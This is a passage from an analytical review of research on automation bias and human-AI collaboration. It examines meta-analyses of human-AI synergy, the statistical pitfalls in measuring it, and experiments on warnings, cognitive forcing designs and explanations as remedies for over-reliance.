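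The 69% is not a rate of automation bias, since nobody did the task unaided. Another table suggests that deference was not the main cause. Its figure was correct, but recognizing this required knowing two ways to account for emissions from purchased electricity. Only 21% of people judged it correctly, so most rejected a right answer from the AI that they would have accepted if they were simply deferring. Participants seem to have misunderstood the rules in both cases, and many would probably have made similar mistakes alone.

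Prose and code can contain both kinds of mistake, such as a miscopied name or a program that runs but does the wrong thing. If the pattern carries over, reviewers will catch the first kind far more often than the second. This prediction extrapolates from single numbers in tables, and a reviewer of a long document also has to find the claims that need checking.

Beck and colleagues made rejecting a figure more work for half of the participants, who had to supply the correct value whenever they marked one as wrong. These participants let more mistakes through but also rejected fewer correct figures. Their overall accuracy was slightly higher, 68% against 66%, although the difference disappeared in a model that included other variables. The extra work made people more reluctant to object but no less accurate overall. It would still be harmful in a job where missing a mistake is worse than raising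 a false alarm.

The first three figures were all correct for half of the participants and all wrong for the rest, but this made no meaningful difference to how people judged the other seven. Beck and colleagues describe no feedback after each table, so people who missed the early mistakes had no reason to lose confidence. The result therefore doesn't necessarily contradict the finding that people use an algorithm less after seeing it err.

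Beck and colleagues linked favourable attitudes to AI with missed mistakes, but this result rests on the fewer than half of participants whose attitudes they had measured a week earlier. Pearson, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making*, found something similar when 295 people judged whether faces were real or made by AI, using guidance that was right half of the time. Among people who believed the guidance came from AI, those with more positive attitudes to AI were worse at telling the faces apart. Trust in humans made no difference among those who believed the guidance came from humans.

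Pearson and colleagues conclude that AI guidance may be "uniquely placed" to bias people. Their evidence doesn't establish this, because attitudes to AI and trust in humans are different things, and they were measured on different scales. Both experiments also show only a correlation, so persuading people to be more sceptical of AI might not make them better at checking.

### Are disengaged online participants the cause?

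Many experiments on AI advice use online workers who do hundreds of small tasks for pay and have no stake in the answers. Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, suggest that this is a large part of why researchers find automation bias. They reviewed studies of AI systems that help people analyse data, many of which also explain their recommendations. By their count, nine found automation bias and four did not. They then looked at who took part:

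| Participants and task | Found automation bias | Did not |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Online workers, task unrelated to their lives | 5 | 0 |
| Experts, task unlike their work | 2 | 0 |
| Experts, task from their own work | 3, with weaker evidence | 4 |

The table's first column adds up to ten, not nine, and Ziadeh and Knoche's list of the nine includes one study twice. Taking the table as it stands, chance alone would put all four negative studies in the bottom row only about 3.5% of the time. But Ziadeh and Knoche chose the categories after seeing the results, so that figure is weaker evidence than it looks. Also, a small study's failure to detect automation bias doesn't show that there is none.

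Even if the pattern is real, lack of effort is only one explanation. Most of the studies that found automation bias asked people to predict something uncertain, such as whether a defendant would reoffend. Online workers know little about such questions, and deferring to an AI can be sensible for someone who has no better information. The results of the two studies of experts on unfamiliar tasks are as consistent with lack of knowledge as with boredom. Experts may also have to answer for their decisions at work, and research cited in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that accountability reduces automation bias.

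If people followed wrong advice because they weren't trying, a bonus for accuracy should help. Beck and colleagues offered half their participants a bonus for being among the most accurate 10%, and accuracy did not improve. Participants also spent about 48 seconds on each of the later tables, which doesn't suggest they were rushing. But the bonus was only £0.75 on top of a payment of £1.95, and a participant with an average chance of winning it could expect just 7.5 pence. A larger bonus might have had more effect.

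The cadet experiment comes closest to a direct comparison because both groups did the same task with the same kinds of advice. Its result fits Ziadeh and Knoche's suggestion and the idea that training helps equally well, because future officers have more reason than survey respondents to care about identifying aircraft. A better test would give online workers and experts the same wrong advice on a task both can do, and pay some members of each group well for accuracy.

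One of the four negative studies, by De-Arteaga and colleagues, examined real decisions by staff at a child-welfare hotline, who used a tool that scored the risk to each child. Because of a technical fault, the tool displayed wrong scores for some calls. Staff were less likely to follow its recommendation when the score was wrong, even though overriding it required a supervisor's approval. This is encouraging evidence that experienced staff can notice a machine's mistakes in real cases. But the wrong scores may still have misled some staff, so the study should not be counted as one without automation bias.

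Clinicians have accepted wrong computer readings even when treating real patients, which rules out the claim that engaged experts doing their own work are immune. The three studies in the bottom row of the table that found automation bias were also of clinicians. The weaker claim that online experiments exaggerate how often experts follow wrong advice is plausible and fits most of this evidence, but nobody has yet measured the size of the exaggeration.

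## Do people with AI do better than either alone?

On average, people perform better with AI than without it, but a person and an AI together perform worse than the better of the two alone. Both comparisons combine the benefit of correct advice with the harm of wrong advice, so neither measures automation bias.

Human augmentation is how much better people do with AI than without it. Human-AI synergy is how much better people with AI do than whichever of the two does better alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, illustrate the difference with an experiment from Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior*. Online workers tried to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. People alone got 55% right, the AI alone got 73%, and people with the AI got 69%. Augmentation was therefore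 14 percentage points, but synergy was −4 points, so people would have done better by accepting every answer from the AI.

In another of the experiment's tasks, people identified birds with an AI that was also right 73% of the time. They scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI, so synergy was 9 points. The samples were small, with about 23 people in each group. The 69% and 90% appear to come from groups that were warned about the kinds of case the AI was weak on. People who saw only the AI's answers did not do significantly better than people alone in either task.

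### Results up to 2023

Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 370 effects from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment measured people alone, the AI alone and the two together. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (augmentation, g = 0.64, 95% interval 0.53 to 0.74) but worse than the better of people or AI alone (synergy, g = −0.23, −0.39 to −0.07).

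Positive synergy is common even though the average is negative, because the effects vary widely. The true synergy effects had a standard deviation of about 1.1 (variance 1.19). If they follow a bell-shaped distribution, about 42% of settings have positive synergy. Similarly, 140 of the 315 raw effects from decision tasks scored on accuracy (44%) were positive.

Much of the variation depended on who was better at the task. These are the averages when Vaccaro and colleagues analysed the two groups separately:

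| Better alone | Effects | Augmentation | Synergy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI | 249 | 0.73 | −0.53 |
| Person | 121 | 0.39 | 0.39 |

When the person alone did better than the AI alone, augmentation and synergy are equal, because both compare the pair with the person. People gained more from working with the AI when it was the better of the two, but the pair still did worse than the AI alone.

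Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. That is plausible, but these averages don't establish it. People improved with AI in both groups, and the pair fell short in one group because it was compared with an AI that did better than people working alone.

The overall average also depends on which tasks researchers chose. AI alone outperformed people alone in two-thirds of the effects. If each had done better in half of them, average synergy would have been about −0.07. As AI improves, it will outperform people on more tasks, so average synergy could fall even if people use AI as well as before.

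Synergy also differed by type of task, averaging −0.27 in decision tasks, where people chose an option or gave a number, and 0.19 in creation tasks, where they produced something open-ended such as text or an image. The difference was significant (p = .006), but the average for creation tasks was not significantly above zero and came from only 34 effects. Vaccaro and colleagues think creation tasks suit collaboration because a person can supply the idea and leave the routine parts to the AI. In most of the decision tasks, by contrast, the AI and the person each made the whole decision, and the person gave the final answer.

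In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, a different team (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed the same 74 papers with another statistical model. They compared experiments in which participants were told the right answer after each case with experiments in which they were not. Average synergy was −0.17 without this feedback and 0.12 with it, but neither figure was clearly different from zero, and only ten of the papers included feedback. The reanalysis makes the negative average look less certain, but it does not show that feedback would produce synergy, because no experiment had randomly varied it.

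### The 2026 update on generative AI

The experiments in the 2024 analysis mostly used older kinds of AI, such as image classifiers. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the exercise for generative AI, which includes chatbots and image generators. They released these results on 26 October 2026:

| | 2024 analysis | 2026 update |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Papers | 74 | 420 |
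| Augmentation | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| Effects behind that figure | 370 | 1,955 |
| Synergy | −0.23 | −0.35 |
| Effects behind that figure | 370 | 171 |

Only the augmentation result benefits from the large number of experiments. Just 54 of the 451 measured the AI alone, so the synergy estimate is based on fewer effects than the 2024 estimate was. The synergy estimate is also sensitive to unusual experiments. Excluding the eight that fitted the model worst moves it from −0.35 to −0.20, which is still significantly below zero.

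People again gained more when the AI was better than they were. Synergy was higher when the person and the AI handled different parts of the work (p = .031), which fits the explanation for creation tasks. But Vaccaro and colleagues tested many features without correcting for the number of tests, and they treat these results as exploratory. They also found that the AI outperformed people mainly in decision tasks and did about as well as people in creation tasks. The difference between task types in 2024 may therefore have been partly due to how well the AI performed relative to people.

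AI agents did nearly all of the update. The process started with 1,759 records from two databases and earlier reviews. An agent then followed citations to and from each qualifying paper, which brought the total to 15,495. A second agent, running OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, read titles and abstracts and kept 2,403. A third, running GPT-6 Astra, looked for a readable copy of each paper, decided whether it qualified, and extracted the averages, standard deviations and sample sizes.

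Vaccaro and colleagues themselves checked only 30 papers at each of three stages (screening, full-text review and extraction). They call this a "sanity check" and do not report how many errors they found. An agent running a different company's model, Claude Fable 5.1, also checked 30 papers at each stage. It agreed with 90% of the screening decisions and 83% of the full-text decisions, and found no wrong average, standard deviation or sample size in the extracted data.

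Even if a sample of 30 shows no errors, nearly 10% of the 420 papers, or about 40, could still have them. Missed studies are a bigger problem. The agents rejected about 13,000 records at screening, and a random sample of 30 would include about 25 of those. If 2% of the rejected records were eligible, the update would lack about 260 papers, but the 25 sampled would probably include none of them. These errors would not necessarily push the averages in one direction, but checks this small can't rule that out.

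### How far the update is a replication

The update is a strong replication in one respect, because it shares almost no studies with the 2024 analysis and covers a different kind of AI system. Chance is very unlikely to explain why both sets of experiments found large augmentation and negative synergy.

It is a weak check on the method because the same three researchers used the same definitions and statistical model, so any flaw in these would affect both results. Berger and colleagues provide the opposite kind of check. They were a new team with a new model, but they used the old studies and the effect sizes that Vaccaro and colleagues had already calculated.

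Synergy was negative in both analyses (−0.23 and −0.35), but the difference is only about as large as its standard error, so it doesn't show whether synergy has changed. The augmentation figures are even less comparable, because the 2024 analysis required studies to have a score for the AI alone and the update did not.

Individual experiments still find synergy with generative AI. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), people used a language model and conventional optimization software to decide how much stock to order. They scored 0.534 on average, about 10% higher than the 0.484 scored by the better of the two alternatives, a person or a language model using the software without the other. This improvement is very unlikely to be due to chance.

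### A benchmark that favours the winner

The definition of synergy creates a statistical bias in both analyses. Researchers test people alone and the AI alone, then use the higher score as the benchmark. Both scores contain some random error, and the higher one is more likely to have been raised by it. The benchmark is therefore too high on average, which lowers measured synergy.

Suppose that people alone, the AI alone and the pair would all score 70% in the long run, so that true synergy is zero. In any one experiment, each measured score varies by chance, with a standard deviation of 3 points. The higher of the two separate scores will then average about 71.7%, while the pair's score will still average 70%. If participants' scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, measured synergy will average about −0.11.

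The distortion shrinks quickly when one side is clearly better, because luck then rarely changes which of them wins:

| True gap between person and AI | Average excess in the benchmark | Effect on measured synergy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 points | 1.7 points | −0.11 |
| 5 points | 0.2 points | −0.02 |
| 10 points | Almost none | Almost none |

The benchmark problem alone is therefore unlikely to explain the average of −0.53 in experiments where the AI was better, at least if the AI's lead was often large. It could explain much of the overall average of −0.23 if many experiments were small and people and the AI were about equally accurate. Some experiments may have been very noisy, since Vaccaro and colleagues note that certain studies measured accuracy on as few as 15 images. But when everyone judges the same images, lucky correct answers from the AI also raise the scores of people who follow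 it, which reduces the distortion.

Neither analysis corrects for this problem. Researchers could avoid it by using half of the test cases to decide whether the person or the AI is better, and the other half to compare that one with the person and AI together. No one has yet done this across many experiments, but the true average is probably somewhat closer to zero than the published figures.

The benchmark is lenient in one respect, because the pair only has to beat one performer's overall score. *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) proposes comparing the pair with the best answer available in each case. If people and the AI made independent errors in the bird task, at least one of them would have been right about 95% of the time. The pair was right 90% of the time, which shows synergy, but on that assumption people sometimes had the right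 answer available and did not choose it. No one could always meet this stricter standard, because that would require knowing which answer was right.

### What a shortfall does not reveal

A pair that scores below the AI has rejected right answers more often than it has corrected wrong ones. The score doesn't show how often it did either. In the hotel review task, the AI would give 73 right answers and 27 wrong ones in 100 reviews. Each of these people would score 69%:

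| Right answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted | Total errors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 27 | 31 |
| 14 | 17 | 31 |
| 24 | 7 | 31 |

The first person catches none of the AI's 27 mistakes, while the last catches 20 but overrides the AI far too often. An employer who saw only that both scored 4 points below the AI might conclude that both should trust it more, but more trust would lead the last person to catch fewer mistakes.

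*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) compares people with an ideal decision-maker who sees both the person's answer and the AI's and always picks the one more likely to be right. It separates the shortfall caused by accepting the AI's answer too often or too rarely overall from the shortfall caused by accepting it in the wrong cases.

They applied this to an earlier experiment in which people answered questions from a law school admission test. People with AI did better than people or AI alone, but well below the ideal. They accepted the AI's answers slightly too often, but this explained little of the shortfall. Nearly all of it came from misjudging which answers to accept. Making these people more sceptical of all the AI's answers would therefore hardly have helped.

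In an earlier experiment with hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than people that even the ideal decision-maker barely beat it. Negative synergy in such a task is weak evidence of how well people use advice, because there was hardly any synergy to gain. Some of the experiments in the pooled averages may have had the same limitation.

In other tasks, people have a good deal of useful information that the AI lacks. Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses, in which combining diagnoses from people and AI systems was more accurate than using either alone because the two made different mistakes. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) argues mathematically that an AI's information can never make people less accurate if they combine it with their own in the best possible way. When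 access to AI does make people less accurate, it is therefore because they combine its advice poorly with what they know.

### Average accuracy and serious errors

Organizations often keep a person involved to stop rare, serious mistakes, but average accuracy may not show whether the person stops them. Suppose an AI makes 10,000 decisions with 95 minor errors and 5 serious ones. One reviewer corrects 20 minor errors and 4 serious ones but introduces 50 new minor errors, leaving 126 errors in total. Another corrects 60 minor errors, introduces 10 and misses all 5 serious ones, leaving 50.

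| | Minor errors | Serious errors | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI alone | 95 | 5 | 99.00% |
| AI with the cautious reviewer | 125 | 1 | 98.74% |
| AI with the tidy reviewer | 45 | 5 | 99.50% |

The cautious reviewer lowers the system's average accuracy and the tidy one raises it. But if a serious error does 100 times as much harm as a minor one, the total harm is 595 units for the AI alone, 225 with the cautious reviewer and 545 with the tidy one.

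A referee raised this objection before the 2024 analysis appeared, according to Nature Human Behaviour's *Peer Review Information*. The referee argued that hospitals and courts insist on human involvement because they worry about unusual cases, and that even a 0.1% error rate can cripple a software system. Vaccaro and colleagues agreed that the point was important and added a passage recommending measures that give more weight to errors with worse consequences. They said that human augmentation was also a suitable measure where the stakes are high.

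Weighting errors by how serious they are would address the objection, but measuring human augmentation would not. Human augmentation compares the person with AI to the person alone, usually on the same average score, so it can rise even when the person lets more of the serious errors through. Neither the average of 0.64 nor the average of −0.23 shows how well people with AI stop its worst mistakes.

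Xu, Dahmani and colleagues came closer to testing this in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026). They gave people questions that resemble oversight work, such as checking facts and detecting deception, and looked at the ones on which GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, was least confident. On these questions, people scored 28.4% alone and 38.3% when they saw the model's two most likely answers with brief explanations. The model alone scored 37.7%, so people with AI did better than either alone, but beat the model by only 0.6 percentage points.

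People's accuracy rose by 17.4 points on questions the model got right but by only 5.3 points, which was not a significant gain, on questions it got wrong, so that synergy did not come mainly from catching the model's mistakes. With 122 questions, the test could have missed a moderate improvement. The model's mistakes were also hard to catch. Across the wider set of questions, the model was wrong 31% of the time, and the majority answer of people working alone was right in fewer than a third of those cases.

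## Do the proposed remedies work?

Several remedies change how much people rely on a machine, but few have clearly made people better at telling its right advice from its wrong. The most promising results either shrank when researchers repeated the experiment or come from tasks that made mistakes easy to see.

Researchers who study algorithm aversion usually call a remedy successful if people use the algorithm more. Those who study automation bias call it successful if people follow wrong advice less. A remedy can pass either test just by raising or lowering trust in everything the machine produces. Suppose people answer yes-or-no questions with a machine's advice, so that rejecting wrong advice always gives the right answer:

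| | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | Score if 50% of advice is wrong | Score if 10% is wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No remedy | 80% | 50% | 65% | 77% |
| More trust in all advice | 90% | 60% | 65% | 85% |
| Less trust in all advice | 70% | 40% | 65% | 69% |
| Better judgment of advice | 85% | 35% | 75% | 83% |

The gap between the two acceptance rates shows how well people tell right advice from wrong. It is 30 points in the first three rows, which all score the same when half of the advice is wrong, and 50 points in the last. But when only 10% of the advice is wrong, more trust gives the best score, even though people then accept 60% of the machine's mistakes. A higher average score therefore doesn't show that people catch more mistakes, and catching more mistakes doesn't show that they judge advice better. A study has to measure responses to both right and wrong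 advice, which many do not:

| Remedy | What the main results cover |
| --- | --- |
| Adjustable forecasts | All advice together |
| Time pressure, effort goals, control over data | All advice together |
| Accountability | Wrong or missing advice |
| Failures during training | Wrong or missing advice |
| Warning before the task | Both right and wrong advice |
| Permanent disclaimer | Both right and wrong advice |
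| Deciding before seeing the advice | Wrong advice, and overall accuracy |
| Explanations of reviews and exam answers | Both right and wrong advice |
| Explanations of routes through a maze | Wrong advice, and overall accuracy |

### Letting people adjust the forecast

The best-known remedy for algorithm aversion is to let people change the algorithm's forecasts. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), tested it in four experiments. In the first three, participants made 20 forecasts for money and chose in advance between their own forecasts and a statistical model's. Some had to take the model's forecasts as they were, while others could make limited changes. These are the shares who chose the model:

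| Task | Participants | No changes allowed | Limited changes allowed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| School students' maths results | 288 | 32% | 76% (by up to 10 percentiles), 73% (any change to 10 forecasts) |
| Airline passengers by state | 1,040 | 47% | 75% (by up to 5 ranks), 77% (any change to 10 forecasts) |
| School students' maths results | 816 | 47% | 71%, 71% and 68% (by up to 10, 5 and 2 percentiles) |

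The increases of 21 to 44 percentage points correspond to a d of roughly 0.5 to 1. The two-percentile limit produced nearly as large an increase as the looser ones. People under that limit moved the forecasts by only 1.33 percentiles on average, when the model was typically off by 17.5, so for practical purposes they were using the model. People who could overrule half of the model's forecasts had arguably only partly accepted it.

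Using the model more often did not always make forecasts more accurate. In the airline task, people who could change ten forecasts by any amount chose the model far more often than people who could change none, yet their forecasts were no more accurate. Some of them made large changes to good forecasts. Limiting the size of each change improved accuracy, although in that task the gain was only marginally significant (p = .097).

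The fourth experiment tested whether the benefit survives seeing the model's errors. For ten forecasts, 818 participants had to use the model, some with the option to adjust it and some without, and then learned how far off the forecasts had been. Satisfaction and confidence fell significantly only among those who could not adjust it. When all participants chose a method for the next ten forecasts, 30% of those who had been able to adjust the model chose to use it with no changes, compared with 12% of the others.

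This is good evidence that a little control makes people more willing to use an accurate model. It is not evidence of better oversight, because a two-percentile limit keeps people from correcting a terrible forecast as well as from spoiling a good one. Dietvorst and colleagues cite research on supply-chain companies in which experts' large adjustments reduced errors and their small ones were unnecessary. A strict limit at those companies would have allowed only the small adjustments.

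### Time pressure and other remedies for aversion

In 2021, management accounting researchers repeated the airline task and tried three other remedies on people who had already seen the algorithm's errors. Without a remedy, 47% chose the algorithm, compared with almost 56% of people who had only 12 seconds for each decision. The shares in the other two groups did not differ significantly from 47%. One group received a fixed $2 and an instruction to "do your best", and the other chose which four of the five facts about each state the algorithm would supposedly use.

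Even the result for time pressure is weak. The researchers used a one-sided test, which can detect only an increase. With 442 people in the two groups, the 95% interval for the difference is roughly 0 to 18 percentage points. More than half of the "do your best" group also chose the algorithm, so the experiment does not show that time pressure works better than the goal.

Time pressure also seems to increase the use of algorithms for an undesirable reason, since it lowered people's confidence in their own forecasts and left their confidence in the algorithm unchanged. People who defer because they doubt themselves would presumably defer to a bad algorithm too. The researchers nonetheless suggest that managers could shorten deadlines or withhold data to get forecasters to use algorithms. That might help if the algorithm is always better than the forecaster, but it would be a poor policy where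 the forecaster's job is to catch errors.

Giving participants control over the data did not work, which suggests that people want a say in the final answer, not just in how the algorithm reaches it. But participants who chose the data, unlike those who had a say in the answer, also believed that the algorithm had to ignore one of the five facts, and this may have made it seem less accurate.

Such remedies look less effective in a meta-analysis than in the adjustment experiments. Capogrosso, Treffers and Welpe (2025), in *Interaction Context is Key*, pooled 89 effects from 32 experimental studies and found an average effect of 0.23. This means that about 56% of the time, a random person who received a remedy would respond more favourably to the algorithm than a random person who did not. Changes to the interaction environment had the largest average effect, 0.55, which raises that figure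 to 65%.

The approaches that Capogrosso and colleagues consider most promising include telling people how many others found the algorithm useful and describing the task as more objective. Neither gives people information about whether a particular piece of advice is right. Both may improve decisions if the algorithm is good, but they would make a bad algorithm just as persuasive.

### Accountability

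Most remedies for over-reliance are meant to make people check more. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000), participants who were told they would have to answer for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions made fewer automation-related errors.

Accountability worked less well with professionals. Mosier and colleagues made some of their 25 airline pilots accountable and found no significant effect on performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable made fewer errors, whether or not the researchers had made them accountable. *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias* (Burdick, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) also bases its conclusion on how accountable people felt.

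A correlation between feeling accountable and checking is much weaker evidence than an experiment that assigns accountability, because conscientious people may both feel more accountable and check more. Still, the pilot study does not refute the experiment that assigned accountability. Twenty-five pilots are too few to rule out a useful effect, and airline pilots already answer for their mistakes, so an experimenter can add little accountability. The remedy may work best on people who would otherwise have no stake in the outcome, such as students and online workers.

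### Practice with failures

Training can expose people to the machine's failures before they rely on it. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey had 24 people run a simulated plant with an automated system that raised alarms and diagnosed faults. During training, some participants experienced faults for which the system gave no alarm. The others were only told that failures might occur.

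Participants who had experienced missed alarms in training later monitored the plant more closely and made fewer omission errors. But they checked the system's diagnoses no more carefully than the others and made as many commission errors. The training seems to have taught them that the alarms could fail, but not that the rest of the system could too. Each group had only about a dozen people, so the lack of an effect on commission errors is uncertain. Still, the difference between the two results is a reason not to train people on only one kind of failure.

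In a related experiment from the same laboratory, people who were given false diagnoses in training later checked diagnoses more thoroughly, though still not completely. In *Misuse of automation*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey varied how long people worked with a diagnostic aid before it failed and whether that failure was their first. Failures affected people's later behaviour more than a run of good performance did.

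These results do not contradict Parasuraman and Manzey's review, because training can reduce errors without preventing them. A more serious gap is that the main results cover only how people respond when the machine fails. Failure training deliberately makes people lose confidence in an algorithm after seeing it err, a reaction that Dietvorst and colleagues (2015) treated as a mistake. Trainees may catch more false diagnoses but also waste more time on correct ones or reject them more often.

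### Warnings that the AI can be wrong

A warning is much easier to provide than training. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) reports three experiments comparing people who received a warning with people who did not.

Participants classified images of fictional tissue samples by whether they contained more dark or more light cells. An AI suggested an answer for each of 60 samples and was wrong about ten of them, all with the same close ratio of dark to light. In the first experiment, some participants read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong. In the other two, the warning said only that AI systems are not infallible and can be biased. The third was a preregistered repetition of the second, with an added group that classified the samples alone. These are the average error rates on the samples where the AI was wrong:

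| Experiment | Participants in all groups | Warned | Not warned | No AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 175 | 13% | 29% | Not tested |
| 2 | 198 | 17% | 30% | Not tested |
| 3 | 243 | 32% | 35% | 4% |

The general warning appeared to prevent nearly half of the errors in the second experiment but had no significant effect in the repetition. The two results are compatible, because the gap between them is only slightly larger than its standard error. Combining them, using the published averages and standard deviations, gives a reduction of about 9 percentage points, with a 95% interval of roughly 1 to 16. That would be a worthwhile reduction from a two-sentence warning. But even with the warning, participants in the third experiment made eight times as many errors as people working alone.

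The effect may have been small partly because participants already knew the AI made mistakes. In the third experiment, 81% of those who had received no warning said they had detected errors, and their average estimate of the error rate was 19%, close to the true rate of 17%. People can apparently know roughly how often a system makes mistakes and still follow it when it is wrong.

When the AI was right, error rates in the experiments were similar with and without the warning, so there is no sign that the warning made people reject good advice. That is encouraging, but anyone who looked carefully could see whether the advice was right. A warning may do more harm in tasks where people cannot check the answer, because it can only make them more suspicious.

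Two of Vicente and Matute's conclusions go further than their data. They recommend stressing the error rate instead of the accuracy rate, but when people read that 80% of recommendations were correct, their own error rate was 20%, not significantly different from the 13% among those who read that 20% were wrong. They also say the warning stopped people from copying the AI's mistake after the AI was switched off. In the third experiment, error rates in that final phase were 15% with the warning, 24% without it and 6% among people who had never used the AI. Only the unwarned group made significantly more errors than people who had never used the AI, but its error rate was not significantly different from the warned group's.

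A warning that stays on the screen may do better than one that people read once. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) tested three changes to a language model's answers in two difficult question-answering tasks, and measured both over-reliance and under-reliance. A permanent disclaimer improved people's decisions about when to rely on the model in only one of the tasks, which used questions from a law school admission test. Highlighting the words the model was unsure of, or removing the direct answer and leaving the reasoning, reduced over-reliance but not under-reliance, and both changes made people take longer. The disclaimer's benefit needs to be replicated before anyone treats it as a general solution.

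### Deciding before seeing the advice

Designs that interrupt automatic acceptance of AI suggestions are called cognitive forcing functions. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca et al., 2021) tested three of them. Participants saw pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. In one design, they decided first and could change their answer after seeing the AI's suggestion. In another, they saw the suggestion only if they clicked for it, and in the third, they waited 30 seconds for it. The comparison groups saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately.

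The AI identified the wrong ingredient in a quarter of the cases. These are the results for choosing which ingredient to remove:

| | No AI | Advice shown immediately | Forcing designs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | Not applicable | 64% | 48% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Correct overall | 42% | 56% | 57% |

The forcing designs recovered nearly half of the accuracy that people lost to wrong advice, but overall accuracy hardly changed. On the stricter test of choosing both the right ingredient and the best replacement, people were correct 35% of the time with immediate advice and 33% with the forcing designs, again not a significant difference.

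The reason is probably that people also followed correct advice less often. Buçinca and colleagues do not report how often people chose the correct ingredient when the AI was right, but their overall figures imply about 72% with immediate advice and 67% with forcing. That 5-point loss nearly cancels the 19-point gain on the quarter of cases where the AI was wrong, because it applies to three times as many cases.

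By the same calculation, the forcing designs would lower overall accuracy if the AI were wrong in fewer than about one case in five. At an error rate of 5%, accuracy would fall by nearly 4 points. These figures are rough, and the loss of accuracy when the AI's advice was right could be due to chance. Forcing could still be worthwhile where the AI's mistakes are dangerous, but it is a poor default when the AI is accurate and the stakes are low.

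The experiment also does not show that deciding first works better than the other two designs. The three did not differ significantly, and fewer than about 50 people saw each one. Simply making people wait may work as well as making them commit to an answer first.

Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulative chatbots, cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three forcing designs did not reduce bias from AI recommendations about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. The failure was clearest among people who do not enjoy demanding mental work, who may need the help most. *Who Does What?* (2026), which classifies the roles people give to language models, mentions research in which forcing made automation bias worse. People cannot benefit from thinking first if they lack the knowledge to reach a good answer, which may explain why forcing works for meals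 but not for predictions of violence.

### Why explanations help in some experiments and harm in others

Many designers hope that people will catch an AI's mistakes if it explains its answers. Bansal and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, tested this with more than 1,500 online workers. Participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered questions from a law school admission test. Some saw the AI's answer with a confidence score, and others also saw an explanation. The explanation highlighted influential words in the reviews or gave a short argument for the AI's answer to the test questions.

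In the beer and law school tasks, explaining the AI's answer raised people's accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong. The two effects nearly cancelled out. For beer reviews, people were 89% accurate with the AI's confidence score alone and 88% accurate when an explanation was added. This matches the second row of the first table, where people trust all advice more.

Bansal and colleagues also tried showing people arguments for the two most likely answers whenever the AI was unsure. They then agreed with the AI less often in those cases, but their overall accuracy did not improve.

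Vasconcelos and colleagues (2022) reached a more hopeful conclusion in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. Participants had to find which of four exits led out of a maze, with help from an AI that was right 80% of the time. The explanation was a highlighted route to the AI's chosen exit. In small and medium mazes, the explanation made no clear difference to how often people accepted a wrong exit. In the largest mazes, where finding the route unaided was hard, it reduced over-reliance. In an exploratory analysis, it also raised accuracy.

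They attribute this to people weighing the effort and benefits of accepting the AI's answer, solving the maze themselves or checking the AI's route. On this account, an explanation reduces over-reliance only if it makes checking much easier than solving. Two more of their experiments support this. When the AI gave the same route as written directions ("left, up, right"), which take effort to trace, people accepted wrong answers about as often as with no explanation. Over-reliance fell when the payment for each correct maze rose from 1 cent to 50 cents. A much smaller bonus made no difference in Beck and colleagues' study, where people checked emissions figures.

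The two sets of results are compatible because the explanations of wrong answers exposed the error in the mazes but not in the law school questions. In the mazes, the route to a wrong exit always went through a wall, so a person who followed it would see the mistake. When a brighter colour marked the part beyond the wall, none of the 15 people who saw that version accepted a wrong answer. For the law school questions, one of the researchers wrote a supporting argument for each answer, including the wrong ones, which gave readers a reason to agree and no comparably clear sign of a mistake.

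The book-review task, the exception in Bansal and colleagues' experiments, also fits this account. Explanations raised accuracy in that task by about 5 points when the AI was wrong. For most of the reviews that the AI got wrong, most people gave the right answer on their own, so participants needed little effort to notice its mistakes.

The newest evidence seems to favour explanations more broadly. In a 2026 meta-analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues found that people gained more from generative AI when it gave an explanation (p = .002). Their 2024 analysis of mostly older systems had found no significant effect of explanations, as Vicente and Matute note.

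This result is consistent with Bansal and colleagues'. If an AI is usually right, an explanation that makes people accept more of its advice, right or wrong, will raise human augmentation, just as more trust raised the score in the example with 10% wrong advice. The association is also exploratory, like the meta-analysis's other results on features of the experiments. Experiments with explanations may differ from the rest in their tasks or participants. The association is not evidence on whether explanations help people notice when generative AI is wrong.

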